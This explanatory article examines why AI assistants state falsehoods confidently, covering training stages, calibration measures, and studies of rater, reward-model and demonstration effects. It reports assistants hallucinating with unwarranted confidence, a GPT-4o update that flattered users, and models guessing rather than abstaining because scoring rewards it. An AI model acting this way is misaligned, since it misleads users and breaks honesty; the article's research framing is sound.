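# Why AI assistants sound sure when they are wrong: rater preference and its rival explanations

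## How an assistant is trained and what counts as overconfidence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The model picks each token using a probability distribution over possible next tokens. These assistants sometimes state falsehoods, often as fluently and confidently as they state truths. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements from a language model. A confident hallucination is a false answer that shows no sign of doubt or that the model assigns a very high probability.

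In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange whose initials do not match. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been a fair answer. ChatGPT did say that the acronym can mean different things in different contexts, but it gave no hint that the expansion it offered might not exist.

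A common explanation for why AI assistants sound sure when they are wrong is that the people who rated answers during training preferred assertive ones. There are at least three other possible explanations, each involving a different stage of training.

### From raw text to a released model

Two well-documented projects show how the training stages work and how much they have changed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and releases the data and intermediate models for every stage, which commercial developers do not do.

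Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. Pretraining adjusts the model to give as much probability as possible to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking sentences as true or false, and that the model receives only examples of fluent writing. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions, though this is less true than it used to be. Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's pretraining with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so an Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on a fair amount of text that looks like an assistant's.

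In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by imitating text, but the text now consists of example answers, known as demonstrations, to the kinds of prompts a user might send. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations covered some 13,000 prompts. Ettinger and colleagues assembled more than two million examples for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, and other language models wrote most of the answers. In both cases, the training teaches the model to imitate the demonstrations, including their tone.

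Next comes preference tuning, which relies on comparisons, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Whoever makes the comparison is the rater. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer and returns a single score r. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, training pushes down the quantity

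loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers a. A lead of one point translates into about 73%. The assistant then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the assistant close to the SFT model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it has seen. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The score is whatever best predicts the raters' choices, and a ranking does not record the reasons behind it.

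It is possible to do without the separate reward model. The method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the objective just described, score minus penalty, and worked out what the ideal assistant would look like. For that assistant, the score of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of

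(probability under the assistant) / (probability under the starting model)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. So the assistant's own probabilities can take the place of r in the loss above, and developers can train on the pairs directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder where the model currently has the pair the wrong way round.

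Ettinger and colleagues used DPO, and no human rater compared the answers for their reasoning model. The preferred answer in each pair came from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. For the version that answers without reasoning first, they added pairs judged by a language model. Human raters' preferences can explain overconfidence in such an assistant only indirectly, for instance if human ratings had earlier shaped the judge or the model that wrote the preferred answers.

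In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the model's answers. Olmo 3's checker for mathematics compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. Ettinger and colleagues also included open-ended chat, which a judge model scored between 0 and 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that for reasoning and agent work, developers often skip preference tuning and go straight to this stage from a model that already follows instructions. The same guide explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one that never occurs. A model that never declines to answer during this stage will therefore not learn to decline from it, even if the grader would have rewarded declining.

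Finally, the developer chooses which model to release from the many candidates that training runs produce with different settings and data. Ouyang and colleagues picked their SFT model by its score from the reward model. Ettinger and colleagues used a suite of benchmarks and then a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists benchmark tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety checks, and a trial in which a small number of users give thumbs up or down and choose between answers side by side. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination at that time, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

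This choice doesn't change any weights, but if the candidates that guess score best on the benchmarks, users get a model that guesses. The effect can also accumulate because developers repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in production systems, preference data, test prompts and reward models all change from round to round. OpenAI takes some of its demonstrations from existing models, so text that shows one release's habits can be used to train the next.

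### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

Claims about overconfident assistants are hard to compare because they rely on different measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the available signals of confidence are not interchangeable. Much of the apparent disagreement about causes may come from treating these signals as equivalent.

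Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Users don't see this number or the per-token average that researchers often use instead. To get the answer probability, multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of about 0.65. The average is the geometric mean of the same probabilities, about 0.87 here, and it avoids penalizing long answers.

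Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses to the reader in words or numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hedges, which lower expressed certainty ("you might have misunderstood"), from strengtheners, which raise it ("I am sure that"). Tone also conveys confidence. DeepSeek's "Of course!" reassures the reader without stating a probability, and a flat statement with no hedge or strengthener also reads as confident.

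Overconfidence can also be a matter of what the model does. A model fails to abstain when it answers a question without a good basis, instead of declining to answer by saying, for example, "I don't know".

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, gives an example. The prompt asked an open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Three attempts are too few to measure anything, but three different dates suggest that the model gave a low probability to each of many dates. If so, those probabilities were reasonable, because the model didn't know the birthday. Its behavior was still wrong, since the prompt had allowed it not to answer,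 and a reader who saw only one of the replies would have seen no sign of doubt.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, just as it should rain on about 70% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single answer. It is also separate from accuracy, since a model that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence in each answer is 50%.

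The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m. Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer.

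| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.18. The model is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the bottom one, but ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so a high value does not by itself show overconfidence. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With all ten in one group, average confidence is 70%, accuracy is 60%, and the ECE drops to 0.10 because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

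A low ECE can also mislead. If the same model attached 60% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would no longer show that the answers it had rated at 90% were right more often than the others. Kalai and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, which has no calibration error even though it hallucinates constantly. ECE suits answer probability, and also stated confidence if it is given as a number. For hedges in ordinary prose, somebody first has to decide what number a word like "possible" stands for. For abstention, it is better to count correct answers, errors and refusals to guess separately.

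### Four explanations and three senses of "cause"

The rater explanation is that people comparing answers prefer confident ones, so preference tuning trains the model to sound confident whether or not it is right. The demonstration explanation is that SFT trains the model on confident answers to questions it could not answer itself, and it learns to produce similar answers. A third explanation is that the model picks up both a confident style and gaps in factual knowledge from pretraining text. A fourth is that accuracy-only grading gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

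These explanations may be compatible, because "cause" can mean at least three things here: the origin of a behavior, where it first enters the model; an amplifier, which makes an existing tendency stronger or more frequent; or whatever keeps the behavior from being trained away. Kalai and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they ask separately why hallucinations arise and why they persist.

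A case of flattery, rather than overconfidence, shows why the distinction matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had probably amplified the tendency, and that the changes as a whole had weakened another signal that had held it in check. The update passed review because the benchmarks and the user trial looked good. This account explains how the tendency grew stronger and why the update was released, but not where the tendency came from.

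All four explanations could likewise apply to the same PGGB answer, each in a different way. Text that begins "PGGB stands for" nearly always continues with an expansion, so a base model would tend to supply one. Demonstrations may then have taught the model to do this in the voice of a helpful expert, raters may have preferred a crisp answer to a doubtful one, and benchmarks may have given developers no reason to prefer a candidate model that said "I don't know".

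These explanations do compete when two of them account for the same step. Demonstrations and rater preference could both explain why an assistant sounds surer than its base model, but preference tuning comes after SFT, so it cannot have caused any part of the change already present after SFT. Accuracy-only grading can also do more than help overconfidence persist. When the same kind of score serves as the reward in RLVR, it acts on the model directly, which makes it a possible amplifier of overconfidence and a rival explanation to rater preference.

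## The case that human raters reward confident answers

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states the strongest form of the rater explanation. Human raters favor answers that are complete and polished, and they mark down answers that admit doubt. The reward model learns to score answers the same way. The assistant is then trained to earn high scores, so it sounds confident whether or not it has grounds to. In one of the paper's examples, from 2024, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute. It acknowledged that it had no access to real-time data only when the user pointed this out.

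The essay makes a philosophical argument and offers no new data. The argument holds only if raters penalize hedges, reward models learn this penalty, and optimization then teaches the assistant to hedge less. Researchers have tested all of these steps, but usually one at a time, on different models and with different measures of confidence.

### What raters penalize

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects people's judgment of facts. The researchers instructed several language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions marked errors in the answers, and a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers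 missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness raises the ratings, since good answers may simply come across as more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the error comparison. Answers under that instruction also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

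Refusals are the closest thing in this study to abstention. In a related experiment with ordinary answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. But the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is rarely the right response. People might be more forgiving of "I don't know" as a reply to an obscure factual question.

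In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted hedges and strengtheners in four public preference datasets that developers train on, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. The raters were thus mildly biased against doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty.

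If raters like strengtheners, they would push an assistant toward phrases such as "I am certain that", whereas if they only dislike hedges, they would push it toward plain statements. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. An assistant that merely stops hedging will therefore sound sure. Teaching raters to distrust strengtheners will do little if the problem is that they mark down honest hedges such as "I think".

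Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair was more truthful, concise, friendly and so on, across 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from all the features together. One feature was whether an answer was more "authoritative and assertive", meaning written in a confident, commanding or forceful way and perhaps lacking nuance. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, but in some variants of the analysis authoritative tone predicted them better.

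No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6%, and truthful answers had an advantage too. This counts against DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters reward truth when they can recognize it. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers choose, without looking anything up, between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Tone probably has the most influence on these harder questions, where raters cannot check the content.

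All of this human evidence comes from 2023 models and from datasets at least as old. Newer work also finds that raters dislike hedges, but with limits. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for describing preference data without choosing the features in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into features, many of which people can put into words. In each of six widely used datasets, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable part of raters' choices. A dislike of uncertainty was among the concepts it found.

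*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 210 people and an AI helper that gave instructions for a puzzle. People judged hedged messages to be less confident and less likely to be correct. But when the experimenters placed the hedges using their knowledge of the right moves, people got better at telling correct messages from wrong ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty brought no similar benefit, because that uncertainty was only a weak sign of error.

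People may even like well-placed hedges. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier user study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better task performance than overconfident wording. Participants in that study had a task to complete, so bad advice could hurt their performance. A rater who compares two answers and moves on to the next pair may never find out which one was right, so a confident manner may be enough to persuade them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human persuaders used hedging words about 40% more often than language models, and suggests that listeners' trust in emphatic speakers helps explain the models' success.

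### What reward models learn

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the datasets in which they had counted hedges. Each prompt asked for a country's capital, and the model scored the opening phrase of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

Under the formula for reward models in the previous section, a lead of 5.89 points predicts that a rater will choose the plain opening over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. Real raters in the training data showed only a slight preference for the plain opening. The test itself may account for part of the exaggeration, since people seldom rate an answer that breaks off before it says anything.

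Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used complete answers and newer reward models. Their five models included the leader of RewardBench2, a public ranking of reward models, and the old OpenAssistant model. They presented each answer in two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". An ideal reward model would score every correct answer above every wrong one, and would score a hedged wrong answer above a blunt wrong one, because the blunt one is more misleading. All five models scored the blunt wrong answer higher than the hedged one. When Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer and left the wrong one blunt, the models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

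Reward models can judge quality without penalizing hedging. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The models then tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they had not. They apparently already had information about whether a hedge was appropriate, but the general penalty on hedging had masked it.

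Reward models also favor high confidence scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score, either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, to answers from a standard test set. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher one, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer in a pair had the high score and the good answer had the low one, the models chose the bad answer much more often than they did without scores.

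It is not obvious that raters taught reward models to favor high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so raters had no chance to reward a "9" over a "2". The reward models may have generalized from how raters treat hedges in ordinary prose. But a reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it could instead have kept an association between confidence and quality from its earlier training. In that case, the bias would originate in the text used for that training and reach the assistant through the reward model.

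### What optimization does to the assistant

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on an assistant. Take two answers to the same prompt that differ only in a hedge, with a score gap of d in favor of the plain one. For the ideal assistant that Rafailov and colleagues worked out,

(odds of plain over hedged, after training) = (odds before training) × exp(d / β)

where β is the constant in their formula, which sets how closely the penalty holds the assistant to its starting point. Suppose raters choose the plain version 55 times out of 100. A reward model that fits their choices exactly has d = log(55/45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An assistant that used to hedge half the time would now hedge about 12% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a larger β would shrink the effect, but raters clearly do not need to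 feel strongly about hedges for an assistant to lose most of them.

Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after preference tuning. They tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters after SFT and again after PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model. They also tested a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before preference tuning, the ratings were spread over much of the scale, and afterwards they bunched near the top.

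However, a model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated. Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they write that it made calibration worse. They tested Llama 3 on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and its calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. On CommonsenseQA without reasoning, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, so some of the added confidence was justified. Mistral 7B's ECE rose on five of the six datasets when it answered directly, but never by more than 0.02.

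Their more telling experiment changed the reward model. They added high and low confidence scores to the answers in existing preference pairs, then trained the reward model further so that high confidence raised the score of a preferred answer and lowered the score of a rejected one. They trained one assistant with this corrected reward model and another with the original, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.22 with the original reward model and 0.12 with the corrected one, at nearly the same accuracy.

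Training with the original reward model also made stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the SFT model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 50%, no better than chance, after training with the original reward model, but was 61% after training with the corrected one. Since the two training runs differed in the reward model, this is good evidence that a biased reward model makes an assistant overconfident. The evidence is limited to numerical confidence in fairly small models, and it does not show that human raters caused the reward model's bias.

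Evidence about ordinary prose is thinner. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. Comparisons of released models at successive training stages can help show when confidence rises, but not necessarily why, because DPO can raise answer probabilities for reasons unrelated to raters' preferences.

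### When the rater is a language model

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, including some in the preference data for Olmo 3, so it matters whether model judges also penalize hedges.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as graders and found that most penalized hedging. The models had a reference answer for each question, and the researchers added hedges or strengtheners to the answers being graded without changing their substance. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form and 73.7% of the hedged versions. For the small Llama 3 model, the figure dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Most judges also marked strengtheners down, though less severely. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the OpenAssistant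 reward model, which scored plain statements highest, then strengtheners, then hedges.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. With the larger Llama 3 model as judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% once hedges were added to the stronger model's answers.

Unlike the model judges, human graders in the same study were about equally accurate however confidently an answer was worded. Nine people, in three groups, graded 100 answers with the reference answer at hand. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with strengtheners and 87.0% for hedged ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model judges did not get their bias by imitating careful human grading. The bias may have come from their own preference tuning, in which hurried raters had no reference answer. Pretraining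 is another possible source, if people who hedge in writing tend to know less about their subject. The experiment can't show which source is responsible. Human raters would still be indirectly responsible if the bias came from preference tuning, whereas a bias from pretraining would support a rival explanation.

A hiring experiment has the same problem. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven language models score answers to job interview questions, and hedged answers scored 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident versions. Interview advice commonly tells candidates to sound confident, so a model could have learned to favor confident answers from text rather than from raters.

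Newer AI judges do not always penalize hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) reworded 96 answers to questions about images without changing their claims. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and added stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the reworded answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average.

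The edit combined hedges with stock phrases, so either could have raised the scores. The judges had also flagged more than half of the original answers as hallucinated, and a hedge on a false claim arguably deserves some credit. Still, the effect carried through to training. In a large set of comparisons labeled by model judges, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones, and a model trained on these comparisons with DPO hedged 2.3 times as often as before. Preference tuning evidently passes on the judges' preferences in wording, so it makes assistants sound more confident only if the judges favor confidence.

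Developers can influence that preference through the judge's instructions. The prompts in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, include a separate honesty rating for whether an answer's confidence "aligns with response correctness". An answer that expresses no uncertainty counts as confident, so a wrong answer stated flatly should score badly even if it never claims certainty. The judge can apply this standard only if it can identify correct answers, and on obscure facts it may be no more accurate than the model it is judging.

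### Whether hedged answers are simply worse

Raters may have good reason to mark down hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, against 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who knew nothing about the subject could therefore do better than chance by judging tone alone. To show that raters penalize hedging itself, an experiment has to present the same answer with and without a hedge.

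| Study | Who judged | Same content? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers | No, the models wrote new answers | Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers |
| Zhou and colleagues, preference data | Mostly people | No | Raters chose hedged texts slightly less often |
| Sharma and colleagues | People | Only by statistical adjustment | Authoritative tone helped predict choices |
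| *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* | People with a reference answer | Yes | Almost no effect of hedges |
| The same study | Five language models | Yes | Most accepted fewer correct answers with hedges |
| Leng and colleagues | Reward models | Yes | Low stated confidence reduced scores |
| Fein and colleagues | Five reward models | Yes | Hedges reduced scores |
| Liang and colleagues | Three language models | Yes, but with stock phrases added | Hedged versions scored slightly higher |

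Nearly all the tightly controlled evidence is about machines. Only one human experiment in the table kept content fixed, and it gave people the reference answer, which removed the uncertainty that would make them rely on tone. None of these studies tested the situation the rater explanation describes, in which people without a reference answer choose between hedged and plain versions of the same answer.

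Research on flattery is another reason to be careful with averages. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the claim that training on preference data leads assistants to flatter users. In its three datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Similarly, a general preference for confident answers could come mostly from questions where the confidence was justified.

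Even so, sensible raters could produce an overconfident assistant. Suppose they always choose the better answer and never penalize hedging itself. If hedged answers are worse on average, hedging still predicts which answers they reject, and a reward model can detect a hedge much more easily than a factual error. The reward model can then learn to subtract points for hedging, and the assistant can raise its score by dropping its hedges without getting any more answers right.

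## The case that assistants copy confident demonstrations

The demonstration explanation does not involve raters. People write demonstrations from their own knowledge, so when a writer includes a fact the model doesn't know, training teaches the model to state it in the tone of someone who does.

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made the argument for imitation learning in general. Behavior cloning means training a system to make expert demonstrations as probable as possible, and SFT is one case of it. Gao imagines an assistant that can ask its user questions. People with plenty of common sense seldom need to ask, so their demonstrations contain few questions, and a model with less common sense learns to ask just as seldom. It then has to guess whatever it is missing. In symbols,

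P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

where x is what the demonstrator writes and h is information that the demonstrator had and the model lacks. A model that has learned P(x) behaves as if it had picked a value of h at random, weighted by its own beliefs, and then written what a person would write after actually observing that value. The guess itself may be reasonable, but it comes with the confidence of someone who did not have to guess. Gao's particular worry was that this happens silently, because nothing in the output marks the guess.

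John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, applied the argument to factual questions in a Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023. The lecture is the subject of the Berkeley News podcast episode *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In one example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer, "Solo". This teaches a model that learned the fact in pretraining to report what it has learned, but teaches a model that didn't to come up with a film title anyway. The demonstration is true in both cases, so checking demonstrations for accuracy does not solve the problem.

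Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a written and expanded version of Schulman's argument, says that developers want a few thousand demonstrations to teach behavior that carries over to every other question. Memorizing the new fact would do no harm, but it isn't what they want from training. If training succeeds and the demonstrations show answering without knowledge, the model will learn to answer other questions without knowledge too. Developers can't easily remove these demonstrations because they don't know what the model knows.

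All three writers expected reinforcement learning to help. Goldberg argued that a model that invents answers during reinforcement learning will mostly get them wrong, receive bad scores and stop inventing them. Schulman thought that demonstrations could teach a model the words for expressing doubt, but that reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to use them. This is nearly the opposite of the rater explanation, in which the later training causes the overconfidence. However, according to The Decoder, Schulman also said that training on human approval rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

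### What imitation teaches on the questions a model cannot answer

Suppose a writer knows the answers to 90 out of 100 questions, and a model knows 50 of those 90. The writer honestly admits not knowing the other 10.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and model | 50 | Correct answer |
| Writer only | 40 | Correct answer |
| Neither | 10 | "I don't know" |

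Suppose also that the model has some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. It still can't tell which of its 50 unknown questions the writer could answer. Among those 50, the demonstrations give an answer 80% of the time and say "I don't know" 20% of the time. If q is the probability that the model gives to "I don't know" on such a question, the part of the training loss that depends on q is

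−0.2 · log q − 0.8 · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.2. A model that imitates perfectly will therefore abstain on a fifth of the questions it cannot answer and guess on the rest.

On 100 new questions of the same kind, the model answers 50 from information it has, abstains on 10 and guesses on 40. If one guess in 20 is right, 52 of its 90 answers are correct, or 58%. The writer's answers used the same confident wording and were all correct. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the information would have abstained 50 times.

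The problem can get worse when a system takes the most probable token at each step, as many do, instead of drawing one at random. If an answer opens with "It is" and an abstention opens with "I", the answer's opening is more probable on every unknown question, at 80% to 20%, so the model never abstains. The sentence then needs a name, and the model gives one even though its probability may be only 1% or 2%. That low probability reflects the model's ignorance, but the wording doesn't show it.

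Imitation can also teach a model to withhold answers it has learned. If the writer knew only 30 of the 50 answers the model has learned, and wrote "I don't know" for the other 20, the model would learn to abstain on 40% of the questions it could answer. Gao and Schulman both pointed this out. Only a writer who knew exactly the answers the model had learned could avoid both errors.

Using a stronger language model instead of people to write the demonstrations does not remove the gap between what the writer knows and what the trained model knows, and may widen it. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more. Stanford's Alpaca project had already trained a small model this way, using answers from another OpenAI model.

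### Changing the answers and nothing else

The example implies that, on questions it knows nothing about, a model should reproduce whatever mix of answers the demonstrations gave to such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested almost exactly this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. An unfamiliar example is a training example whose answer the base model does not know. The researchers reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each one, but can still lower its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar examples look like in general. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess", which in the example above is the 80–20 mixture.

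One experiment compared three ways of training the base model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The unfamiliarity of each question was measured by how many of 12 answers sampled from the base model were wrong. The first version was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained on correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen at random.

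The first two models answered most familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model abstained about as often on easy questions as on obscure ones. The second model's behavior therefore depended on having "I don't know" examples for questions the model couldn't answer, not just on the number of those examples.

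In a multiple-choice experiment, models tended to answer unfamiliar questions with the same mix of letters they had seen for unfamiliar examples in training. One model was trained on correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and on unfamiliar test questions it drifted toward an even split over the four letters. For a second model, the answers to familiar training examples were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, it drifted toward an even split between B and C. Both models still favored the correct letter on familiar questions.

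A model trained only on correct demonstrations, with no raters involved, answered unfamiliar questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Rater preference is therefore not necessary for that kind of failure.

Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning does not automatically fix the problem. They gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty for it. Both choices make sense under the scoring, because a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. Goldberg's hope that reinforcement learning would discourage invention therefore depends on abstentions scoring better than errors.

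Reward models can learn the same habit. A reward model tended to score any unfamiliar answer as correct when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct. An assistant trained against such a model could get high scores by inventing things unfamiliar to it.

### Rewriting demonstrations in ordinary training data

Trivia sets made up only of bare questions and answers differ greatly from the mixed data that developers use. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a general SFT dataset and four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to estimate how much giving one training example slightly more weight would change the models' abstention on 300 questions that have no good answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world.

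The researchers took sets of examples amounting to 2.5% of the data from both ends of the resulting ranking. One of the examples that supposedly discouraged abstention asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?" The question allowed for an admission of ignorance, but the demonstration compared the two pieces at some length.

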